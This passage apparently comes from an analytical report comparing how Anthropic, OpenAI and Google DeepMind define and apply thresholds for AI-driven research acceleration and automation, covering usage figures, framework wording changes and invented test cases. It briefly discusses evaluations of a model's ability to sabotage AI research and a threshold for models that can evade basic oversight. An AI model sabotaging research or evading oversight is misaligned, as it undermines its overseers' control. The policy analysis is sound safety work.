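| Unassisted success, tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% in March | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% in March | 35% |
| Agent running time per human workday, in 8-hour days | 3.1 in mid-August | 5.7 |
| Median daily use per researcher, at public prices | Over $600 in mid-August | $2,400 |

In May, the agents' total running time was still below the research staff's total working time. By October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Over a working year of 250 days, the median of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, which is comparable to the cost of hiring another person for each researcher. These figures overstate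 what OpenAI pays, since it does not buy its own models at public prices, and they measure usage rather than results.

The September figures include some evidence of what the agents were replacing. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Much of the help a research engineer's assistant would provide is with stuck experiments, so these declines are closer to the framework's idea of impact than running time or spending is.

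Agents were also taking on more kinds of work. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### What the success rates can support

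The doubling of unassisted success from March to October is the most direct evidence of improvement, but part of it could come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones throughout the period. Their overall success rate would still double, from 23 to 46 percent, if the share of easy tasks rose from 26 to 72 percent.

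A shift that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which should make success harder. However, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

OpenAI's counting method may also overstate the agents' success rates. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Outcomes are hardest to establish in open-ended research, so the rates probably reflect performance on well-defined tasks more than on open-ended ones.

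Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Researchers who spoke to OpenAI criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

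OpenAI's 46 percent isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's R&D work in August. Anthropic estimates the share of all its work that AI leads under human supervision, weighting the work by how long it would take people and relying partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers choose to give them, and a company could have a high success rate because its researchers delegated very little.

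### Would a literal reading have put High earlier?

A literal reading of "impact", as an effect that has already occurred, might have put OpenAI at High before its tests did. OpenAI had just rated GPT-6 Astra below High when it wrote in September that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The framework's stated reason for the High level is that reaching it suggests such an acceleration may be starting.

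Two rough calculations help to compare the agents' impact with an assistant's. The first uses OpenAI's survey of 101 people for the November report. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each remaining person is worth

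10 / 6 ≈ 1.7

people working without agents. The agents would then add about two thirds of a colleague per researcher.

The answer is hypothetical and has the same weaknesses that METR criticized in Anthropic's self-reported gains. It probably overstates the gain even if respondents judged correctly, because a manager who had to give up four of ten people would keep the six most productive, and a smaller team spends less time coordinating. The comparison is also with having no frontier agents now, while the framework's baseline is 2024, when researchers already had weaker AI tools.

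The second calculation uses the success rates. Suppose a researcher delegates a task and does it personally whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, and instructing it and checking its work take no time, the researcher gets through such tasks

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. For tasks of two to four hours, this gives 1.3 in March and about 1.85 in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it gives about 1.15 and 1.5. Instructions and checks reduce the gain. If they take an hour for each three-hour task, the October figure falls from 1.85 to about 1.15.

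Checking a model's results can take a lot of time. The day after OpenAI published its internal model's mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects a similar burden in AI research, as agents propose more improvements than people can easily review.

But the formula leaves out some of the agents' value. It counts a task as a failure if a person had to step in, even if the agent did most of the work. People often stepped in on the longer tasks that succeeded. The formula also doesn't count experiments that researchers would never have started without agents.

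These estimates put the gain in October between 1.15 and 1.85, and whether that meets the High definition depends on how much an assistant adds. If a good assistant adds half as much output as the researcher, the standard is 1.5, and OpenAI could well have passed it by October, before it released a model rated High. If the assistant adds as much as the researcher, the standard is 2, which is above all of these estimates. The lower standard seems more natural, because an assistant takes direction and takes some of the researcher's time. So it seems somewhat more likely than not that a literal reading would have put OpenAI at High earlier than its tests did.

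### The case for a later date

There are also good reasons to think that a literal reading would have delayed the rating. The framework refers to every researcher, but use is very uneven. If the gains are concentrated among people who run many agents at once, the average gain could be large even if much of the staff saw little change. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so some of the lighter users may do work that agents help with less.

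OpenAI's other evidence of impact is hard to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher has risen, but so has the company's computing power. OpenAI also expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity. There may not yet be proof that AI has caused a gain as large as an assistant would provide.

The interviews also suggest that Codex contributed key ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra but not to GPT-6 Astra. If so, its effect on research may have become much larger during the autumn, around the time the tests began to indicate High. A realized threshold would then have applied no earlier than the tests indicated High, and probably later, because a new idea's effect becomes clear only after OpenAI has trained and evaluated the model that uses it.

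The delay is easier to see for a single model. When GPT-6.2 Astra was released, it had a record only inside OpenAI, where researchers had also been using other models. To rate Astra on its realized impact, OpenAI would have had to separate its contribution from theirs. The framework assigns the High rating to models, but the company could have reached the framework's level of impact by October without being able to tell which model was responsible.

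## Google DeepMind's two levels: their wording and their use on Gemini models

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). It has one for models that accelerate AI progress and another for models that can do AI research without people. In 2024, a model reached either level if it could do what the level described. Since September 2025, the acceleration level has applied only to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI progress, while the automation level still depends on what a model can do.

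Google DeepMind kept the same test when it changed the wording. In November 2025, it decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the acceleration level because the model scored too low on a set of research engineering tasks. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, included a finding about acceleration itself.

| Version | Acceleration level | Size and baseline | Automation level | Cost condition |
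|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Could" accelerate research if widely deployed | For example, 3 times the pace of algorithmic progress | "Could" automate all of AI R&D | A fraction of human labor costs |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Can or has been used" to accelerate progress | For example, 2 times the 2020–2024 rate | "Can" automate all of AI R&D | Competitive with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0, September 2025, and 3.1, April 2026 | "Has been used" to accelerate progress | "Substantially" faster than "historical rates" | "Can" automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Roughly comparable, all costs included |

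### From "could" to "has been used"

In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, a model reached the acceleration level if it "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely". Because of the phrase "if deployed widely", an unused model could qualify. So could a model that would speed up other groups' research by a comparable amount. This matters because a group with weaker models of its own might gain more from stealing a Google model than Google gains from using it.

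Google DeepMind's 2024 example of a large enough effect was tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, which includes better methods but not extra chips. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) instead gave the example of AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The lower number did not necessarily make the level easier to reach, because it applied to all AI progress. As in Cotra's calculation, if better methods normally account for half of all progress, tripling their pace doubles the overall pace, so the two examples set the same standard. If methods account for two thirds, the 2024 example equals about 2.3 times the normal overall pace, which is slightly stricter than the 2025 example.

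Version 2.0 also introduced the phrase "can or has been used", which is ungrammatical but presumably means "can be used or has been used". Any model that people have used to accelerate progress can be used that way, so adding "has been" brought in no additional models. At most, it made clear to evaluators that an observed acceleration would count as proof.

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind deleted "can or", the part of the phrase that had determined when a model first reached the level. A model that could triple the pace of research but had not yet done so would have reached the level in August 2025 but not in October. Version 3.1 (2026) has the same wording as version 3.0.

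Google DeepMind also removed the numbers. Progress now has to accelerate "substantially" from "historical rates", and the company defines neither term. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose AI capabilities improved by 10 points a year on some scale from 2020 to 2024, by 15 points in 2025 and by 20 in 2026. The 2026 pace is twice the 2020–2024 rate, which matches the example in version 2.0, but it is 1.85 times the 2020–2025 average and only 1.33 times the 2025 pace. Any of these three earlier periods could serve as the historical baseline. Anterola and colleagues argued for a fixed baseline because of this difficulty.

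The words "resulting in" mean that use of the model has to contribute to the acceleration, so acceleration that came only from buying more chips would not count. The model doesn't have to be the main cause, and Google DeepMind doesn't say how much the model has to contribute.

It is also unclear whose progress has to accelerate. The automation level refers to teams at Google, but the acceleration level refers only to "AI progress". If Google doubled its own pace while the rest of the industry continued as before, progress across the industry would rise by much less than double. Google's own pace seems the more sensible measure, since the company can observe it directly, and Google DeepMind says it may use information about its "own progress at accelerating ML R&D" as evidence. (ML stands for machine learning.)

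Finally, the level describes what one model has done, although Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If research speeds up after researchers start using one Gemini model for coding, another for checking experiments and a third for writing reports, it is hard to say which model has reached the level. None of them may have, if no single model contributed enough.

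### What it means to automate "any team"

The automation level has always depended on what a model can do. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 required a model to be able to automate the whole process of AI research and development. Version 3.0 and later versions require it to be able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities.

"Any team" can mean every team or at least one. If a model has to be able to replace every team, the level is close to the old one, because the teams together do most of the research. If one team is enough, a model could reach the level by replacing a small group that does routine work, such as cleaning data, while the rest of the lab still depended on people.

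The first reading fits the level's purpose better. Google DeepMind recommends very strong security at this level because someone with enough computing power could use such a model to reach much more powerful capabilities quickly. A model that could only clean data would not give a thief that ability. But the wording also allows the easier reading, and whether a model is found to have reached the level could depend on which reading is used.

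The cost condition has become easier to meet. In 2024 a model had to do the work for a fraction of what people cost. Now it only has to cost about the same. If a team costs $10 million a year, a model that does its work for $9 million meets the current condition but probably would not have met the 2024 one.

The version in between was stricter than it looks, because Google DeepMind compared the model's cost with that of people who use AI tools. If the $10 million team spends another $1 million on AI tools and gets twice as much done, the work it used to do for $10 million now costs $5.5 million. A model that does everything alone has to compete with that lower price. Google DeepMind left this comparison out of version 3.0, though the phrase "all-inclusive costs" may lead to the same result, since the real costs and output of a Google team already reflect the tools it uses.

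A model can now reach the automation level sooner, because the cost condition is easier to meet, but it can reach the acceleration level only later, because the wording no longer includes "can". A model could even reach the two levels in the reverse of the expected order. A newly trained model that could replace any research team would be at the automation level immediately, but it would not be at the acceleration level until people had used it and progress had sped up.

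### The reasons for the change

The framework does not explain why it now requires a model to have been used. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. This reason applies to every risk in the framework, and it does not obviously explain why a level should depend on an observed effect rather than an ability.

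Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company's assessments now look more directly at expected real-world harm and less at a model's capability in isolation, which could explain the change more specifically. An ability to accelerate research does no damage while nobody uses it, so a company that wants to reserve its strictest measures for actual dangers may prefer to wait until a model does accelerate research.

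The same report suggests why Google DeepMind dropped the numbers. It considers four ways automated AI research could cause harm: attackers could build dangerous AI more easily, developers could come to depend on AI systems they can't trust, uneven automation could destabilize relations between states or concentrate economic power, and progress could outrun human oversight. Google DeepMind calls these threats abstract, uncertain and without historical precedent, so it doesn't try to calculate how a given model would affect them. Instead, it set the levels where, in its overall judgment, stronger safeguards are needed. Without an estimate of how much harm a doubled pace would do, it has little reason to prefer a factor of 2 to 1.5 or 3.

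Neither explanation fits the safeguards well. The main requirement at the acceleration level is security against theft, which Google DeepMind justifies by the danger of unrestricted access to "models at this level of capability". A thief benefits from that capability whether or not anyone at Google has used it. The company also still defines its critical levels in general as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, and "has been used" does not describe a capability.

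### Security levels and safety cases

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described several grades of security and deployment safeguards but had not yet matched them to its critical levels. It matched them in version 2.0 and presented this as a way to identify where the strongest efforts against theft are needed (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The company uses a scale from RAND, a research institute, that rates security from 1 to 5 by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. For the acceleration level, it recommends RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal organizations and insiders and may include measures that prevent any one person from accessing the model's weights on their own. For the automation level, it recommends level 4, higher than for any other critical level in the framework. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states and may include isolated weights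 and more secure data centers. Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has recommended "2+", RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, but Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than recommended if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. For the automation level, it emphasizes that the whole field has to adopt security level 4.

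The other main requirement is a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. For a model at either research level, someone with the appropriate authority at Google must accept the safety case before the company releases it. Version 3.0 also required this before "large scale" internal use. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind changed this to "high-risk" internal use and gave the automation of AI research as an example. A small team using a model to automate research could therefore now need approval, while many employees using it to write emails would not.

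Google DeepMind requires these deployment safeguards only for using the model, not for developing it further. It has also dropped some earlier language about pausing. In version 1.0, it said that if suitable safeguards were not ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, it said that a response plan "may involve" a hold. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it instead lists the conditions under which it will consider a model's risk acceptable. The security conditions still apply to development, so a model that failed them would presumably have to wait, but the company no longer says so.

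### An approval that comes too late

The rule about internal use works well for the automation level. Google DeepMind can test whether a model can replace research teams, and if it can, the company must approve a safety case before its researchers use the model.

A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to accelerate research, and using a model to automate research is itself high-risk internal use. So Google DeepMind doesn't have to make a safety case for that level until after the use that the case is supposed to govern. By then, the company has already run the risk that its staff would depend on a model they can't trust.

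The timing of assessments adds to the problem. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. By then, the model may have been used internally for only a few weeks, too short a time to affect AI progress much. The company repeats the assessment for later versions that are materially more capable. But an unchanged model's effect on research can grow as more researchers adopt it and build tools around it, so a model that was below the acceleration level at release could reach it six months later.

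Google DeepMind says it manages risk both before and after deployment, so it can reassess a model it has already deployed. But the framework doesn't make heavier use of an unchanged model a reason to do so.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind partly filled the gap by introducing "tracked capability levels", which cover significant but less than severe risks. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind must then assess the risk of misalignment periodically, including in high-risk internal use. Because this level depends on ability, a review can come before any acceleration of AI research. But the level is based on stealth, so a model that was excellent at research but poor at deception would not reach it.

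### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. When a model crosses that threshold, the company examines it more closely and draws up a response plan, which in most cases means safeguards.

In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design the tests so that a model would pass them before it came within that margin of a critical level. At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated, a sixfold increase takes about six months. If AI progress doubled its pace, the kind of change the acceleration level is about, the same increase would take three months and the warning time would halve.

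Later versions contain no such numbers. Google DeepMind now says an alert threshold should flag a level that a model may reach before the next assessment. It also says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress is too fast for the existing margin.

Cybersecurity shows how the system works. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind confirmed that it had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the company's older test, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind also gave it 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it solved none from start to finish. The company concluded that the model was above the alert threshold and below the critical level, and kept its cyber safeguards in place. People therefore had some protection while the model was still below the critical level,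 and the new challenges kept the company from overreacting to results on an older test that had become too easy.

An alert threshold of this kind could do much to offset the delay in a trigger that waits for observed effects, because a high test score would prompt Google DeepMind to act while the acceleration was still only possible. This would, in effect, restore a threshold based on what a model can do.

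How much the alert softens the trigger depends on what sets it off, which Google DeepMind has left itself room to choose. In version 3.0, it said that the alert thresholds for research could be based on information about its own progress instead of test scores. Such an alert would go off only once research had begun to speed up. It would still be of some use because it would come before a "substantial" acceleration, but it would not protect a model that had not yet been used. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says that any alert threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information.

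Crossing the alert threshold also requires less of the company than reaching the critical level does. The company has to assess how close the model is to that level and make a plan. If it finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may be to raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has become too easy, as in cybersecurity, but outsiders can't tell whether the change was justified or just convenient unless the company publishes where the threshold was and why it moved.

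### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind has relied on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024 with results from human experts. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench and concluded that the model had reached neither research level. Under Version 2.0, then in force, a model could reach the acceleration level through ability alone, so a test of ability was the right kind of evidence. By the time Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, it had removed "can or" from the level's wording, but it still used RE-Bench.

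| Model | Published finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Neither level reached | RE-Bench |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Neither level reached | RE-Bench score "substantially below" the alert threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | "No significant end-to-end acceleration"; people still involved in the automated parts | A holistic assessment, separate from the assessment against the critical levels |

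RE-Bench has seven tasks that each take people several hours. Google DeepMind left out two that need internet access. In one of the remaining five, the model has to make a training program run faster without changing what the program does. In another, it has to use small experiments to predict the best design for a large training run.

Google DeepMind did 24 runs of Gemini 3 Pro on each task, with a limit of two hours per run. It then repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random (a 32-hour budget) and took the best score from each draw. For the task about predicting a large training run, it used the average instead, because the model has no access to its own score there and so couldn't choose its best attempt.

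Taking the best of 16 attempts is generous. If a model finds a good solution only 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

Taking the best of sixteen answers gives the model plenty of chances, so a low score is more convincing. But a high score is harder to translate into an effect on research, because few researchers have an automatic scorer that can pick out the one good answer.

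Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the two tasks described above and about the same on the other three. If the older models had scored equally on all five tasks, doubling two of the scores would have raised the average by 40 percent. Google DeepMind reported that the combined score was still "substantially below" the alert threshold. It published a chart of scores by task, but neither the combined score nor the threshold, so readers can't calculate how many more jumps of that size it would have taken to reach the threshold.

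Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models but unable to do complex sabotage consistently, and thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own inside the company. These findings help assess how dangerous it would be to rely on the model for research, but not whether research had accelerated.

### Can a test score rule out an acceleration?

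Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the automation level because its RE-Bench score was far too low. This inference is sound for the same reason as the one from Anthropic's early task suites.

The company then concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the acceleration level either, on the grounds that the model was below the alert threshold for automation and so was "not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress". That level depends on whether people had accelerated progress with the model, but Google DeepMind based its answer on whether they could have.

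If the model really could not accelerate progress, the answer is correct, since nobody can have used it to do so. But a low automation score probably does not show that, because a model may speed up research a great deal by helping people long before it could replace them. Anthropic, for example, declared its threshold met a year later, although its newest model did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

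Google DeepMind explains in the same report that it has a level for each capability because the two would probably appear together, but either one alone could increase some of the risks. If a low score for automation always ruled out acceleration, the acceleration level could never apply first and would serve little purpose.

The company argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to accelerate progress. This holds if the rest of the work is harder for models than the tasks in the test. Much of it probably is, because RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and automatic scores, and models tend to do worse without them. But some research work is easier, such as looking up an error message, summarizing a paper or watching a training run overnight. A model might save researchers many hours on such jobs without writing a good solution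 to any RE-Bench problem.

Even so, the conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro was probably right. The model had only just been released, so a large acceleration at Google because of it would have been surprising. Even at Anthropic, METR measured the faster pace only from October 2025 on.

The same argument becomes less reliable as models improve, because a test score can rule out an observed acceleration only when the model is too weak to have helped much. A high score would not show that a model had reached the acceleration level, because ability does not always lead to faster progress. For all but very weak models, Google DeepMind therefore needs evidence of what has happened to its research.

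If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as if it had. It did this at first for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and biological and chemical weapons, until further analysis showed that the model was below the level. Under the same rule, if Google's pace had risen and nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to Gemini, the company would have to treat the model as if it had reached the acceleration level. But this works only if Google DeepMind examines its pace, and its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro for AI research included no historical rate, current rate or data on how its own researchers used the model.

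### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind last updated the model card for Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, eleven months after the card for Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Model cards* list. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts automated research under loss of control. The company assessed the model against its critical and tracked levels there, then carried out a separate "holistic assessment" of the risks from AI research.

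The holistic assessment finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some components of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

The finding on acceleration is much closer to the wording of the acceleration level than anything in the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, because it concerns what has happened to research. If the finding is correct, and "significant" in the finding sets no higher bar than "substantially" in the level, then neither Gemini 4 Argon nor any earlier Gemini model has reached that level at Google.

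"End-to-end" presumably refers to the whole path from an idea to a better model. In the earlier calculation, a model that made coding ten times as fast sped up overall progress by only about a third, so Google DeepMind could observe such a gain and still find no significant end-to-end acceleration. That standard suits a level about AI progress, but such a finding would be less reassuring about the oversight gap.

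The finding on automation describes current practice, but the automation level still depends on what a model can do. People may remain involved because the model cannot do the work without them, because Google requires them to approve the model's work, or because they have not yet changed their habits. Only the first reason shows that the model is below the level. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had used a test of ability to answer a question about use. Using a finding that people remain involved to answer a question about ability would have the reverse weakness.

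### Nine minutes of reliable work

Google has also begun to publish figures on how well its models do on real internal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares data from the Gemini 4 Argon card and OpenAI with what benchmarks would suggest. The measure is the 80 percent time horizon, which is like METR's 50 percent horizon but requires success four times out of five.

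From benchmark scores, Naam estimates that the best models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. This is 177 times the figure from inside Google, which implies that the internal horizon is

26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 0.15 hours,

or about nine minutes. For OpenAI the ratio is 133, which gives about twelve minutes. When Naam instead estimates the horizon of a comparable model, the benchmarks give about 41 times Google's internal figure, or roughly six hours. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier.

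This gap matters for any threshold that relies on tests. If a model can work reliably for six hours on benchmark tasks but only nine minutes on the tasks Google's staff give it, a benchmark score could set off an alert well before the model has much effect on research. It is better for an alert to come too early than too late, but the score would be badly misleading as evidence that the model had reached the acceleration level itself.

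A nine-minute horizon may not rule out acceleration, because the figure depends heavily on requiring 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours without help, even though their 80 percent horizon is about twelve minutes. Their success rate apparently falls slowly as tasks get longer. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or a missing file, the 80 percent horizon will be very short however good the model is at long tasks.

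A rough calculation shows how much the horizon leaves open. Suppose that a fifth of a researcher's working time goes to tasks of about nine minutes, that the model succeeds at 80 percent of them, and that the researcher does the rest personally. Ignore the time for instructions and checking. If the model is no help with longer tasks, the work takes

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.2 times as productive. If the model also succeeds at 40 percent of the longer tasks, the work takes

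0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

of the original time, and the researcher is about 1.9 times as productive. Under the square-root relation used earlier, AI progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.1 in one case and 1.4 in the other. Only the smaller figure fits comfortably with "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and both are consistent with a horizon of nine minutes.

A time horizon measures what models achieve on individual tasks, but the acceleration level depends on the rate of AI progress. To check Google DeepMind's finding, an outsider would need to know how fast Gemini models improved in some earlier period, how fast they are improving now, and how much of the difference the company attributes to AI. METR estimated all three for Anthropic. Naam credits Google with starting to follow OpenAI's example on openness and wants AI companies to compete to publish the most.

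## The three wordings applied to the same cases

Currently, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have seven triggers for AI research automation. Three depend on what a model can do, two on an acceleration that has already happened, and one on an acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. The seventh, OpenAI's High level, can be read as depending on either what a model can do or what has already happened.

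| Company | Level | Verb | Quantity | Size of change | Baseline | Duration | Evidence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | "would be able to" | Work of all its research scientists and engineers | Full substitution, within 5 times the cost | Current staff | None | Judgment about each new model |
| Anthropic | Acceleration | "observe or expect" | Rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | Double | Pace expected without AI, or fastest extended past pace without much AI help, whichever is higher | None for the faster pace | Benchmark trends, leading indicators, forecasts |
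| OpenAI | High | "impact is equivalent to" | Help to researchers | A mid-career engineer as an assistant for each | Researchers in 2024 | None | Research engineering tests |
| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | "capable of" | Research ability | "Superhuman" | Human scientists | None | No separate tests for GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | "causing" | Time per model generation | One fifth | 2024 | "Several months" | No separate tests for GPT-6.2 |
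| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | "has been used" | Rate of AI progress | "Substantially" faster | "Historical rates" | None | RE-Bench, later a finding on end-to-end acceleration |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | "can" | Work of any Google team that improves AI | Full automation at comparable cost | That team | None | RE-Bench |

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had different research triggers. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two, but these have different baselines. A company whose pace had tripled since 2024 because of extra chips alone would need to reach six times the 2024 pace to meet Anthropic's trigger. OpenAI has to halt development at Critical, while Anthropic has no unconditional duty to halt anything when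 progress doubles.

### Five cases

Five invented cases show where the triggers diverge:

- Unused model: a developer trains a model that could do all the work of its research staff at the same cost, but keeps it out of internal use.
- Chip shortage: AI lets researchers produce four times as much, but progress rises only 1.3-fold because computing power is short.
- Mixed causes: progress doubles, but half of the gain comes from more computing power.
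- Short spurt: AI raises the pace of progress fivefold for two months, and then the pace falls back.
- Rival's model: a developer's progress doubles because its staff use a rival's model.

In every case except the unused model, the developer is assumed to have no model that could replace its research staff or outperform the best scientists. AI is also assumed to have contributed nothing to the old pace. "Yes" means the trigger applies.

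| Trigger | Unused model | Chip shortage | Mixed causes | Short spurt | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, acceleration | No | No | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| OpenAI, High | Undecided | Yes | Undecided | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Undecided | No | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No | Undecided | Undecided | Yes | No |
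| Google DeepMind, automation | Yes | No | No | No | No |

In none of the five cases do all three companies clearly cross a threshold.

### A model that nobody uses

Anthropic and Google DeepMind would both have crossed a threshold, because each has a trigger for models that can replace researchers. Their acceleration triggers would not apply. Anthropic could expect an acceleration if it planned to use the model soon, but it would not need that forecast to cross the threshold.

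OpenAI's position is less clear. The model would be High if "impact" refers to ability, and OpenAI's practice suggests it does, since it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High mainly on tests. OpenAI's general description equates Critical with fully automated AI research, which this model could do, but its definition requires either a superhuman agent or a fivefold pace. A model that only equals OpenAI's staff would fit the description but not the definition. The definition presumably takes precedence, though a model that does the same work 30 times as fast as a person might count as superhuman.

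A capability wording also helps only if someone tests the model. OpenAI applies its framework to deployments, including major agents that only its own staff use, and adds a test during development if it forecasts a severe risk. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and examines earlier versions "as appropriate". A developer that neither sold nor used a model might never have to run the assessment that would show the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August risk report, however, covered an unreleased model.

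The gap is larger for a somewhat weaker model that could triple the pace of research with people still in charge, but could not replace them. If the developer let no one use it, no trigger at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would apply, and at OpenAI only the High threshold might. Google DeepMind's wording "can or has been used" covered such a model until September 2025, and Anthropic's "could compress" covered it for the five weeks that version 3.0 was in force.

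### Four times the output, 1.3 times the progress

OpenAI's High level applies here on either reading of "impact", as long as the gain reaches researchers generally. Four times the output is more than researchers would gain from having one human assistant each. The chip shortage doesn't weaken the comparison, because researchers with human assistants would run short of chips too.

Anthropic's acceleration trigger does not apply, because it measures progress rather than productivity, and 1.3 is well below 2. But it could apply because of a forecast. Suppose a data center due to open next year would raise the pace to 1.2 without AI and 2.4 with it. The expected pace would then be at least twice both of Anthropic's baselines. If further acceleration also seemed likely, Anthropic could cross the threshold because it had ordered more chips, even if its models had not changed.

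For Google DeepMind, the result depends on whether 1.3 times counts as "substantially" faster. It probably doesn't, since the company's last numerical example was a doubling, but the current framework gives no number. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and that judgment would decide this case.

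This case could be more dangerous than a 1.3-fold pace suggests. Three quarters of the research output would not exist without AI, and the same number of people would have to oversee all of it. Zinner quotes a warning in Anthropic's November filing that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to accelerate its work. That could happen whether or not the extra output speeds up progress. Anthropic's separate sabotage threshold might well apply here, and it calls for reports on the models' behavior and on how the company monitors them.

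### When chips and AI both contribute

Let the old pace be 1, so that the new pace is 2. If half of the gain comes from extra computing power, the pace without AI would be 1.5, and AI has made progress

2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33

times as fast. Anthropic would need a pace of 3.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If AI accounts for a share *s* of the gain, the pace without AI is 1 + (1 − *s*)(*r* − 1), where *r* is the current pace. Requiring *r* to be at least twice that amount gives

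*r* ≥ 2*s* / (2*s* − 1),

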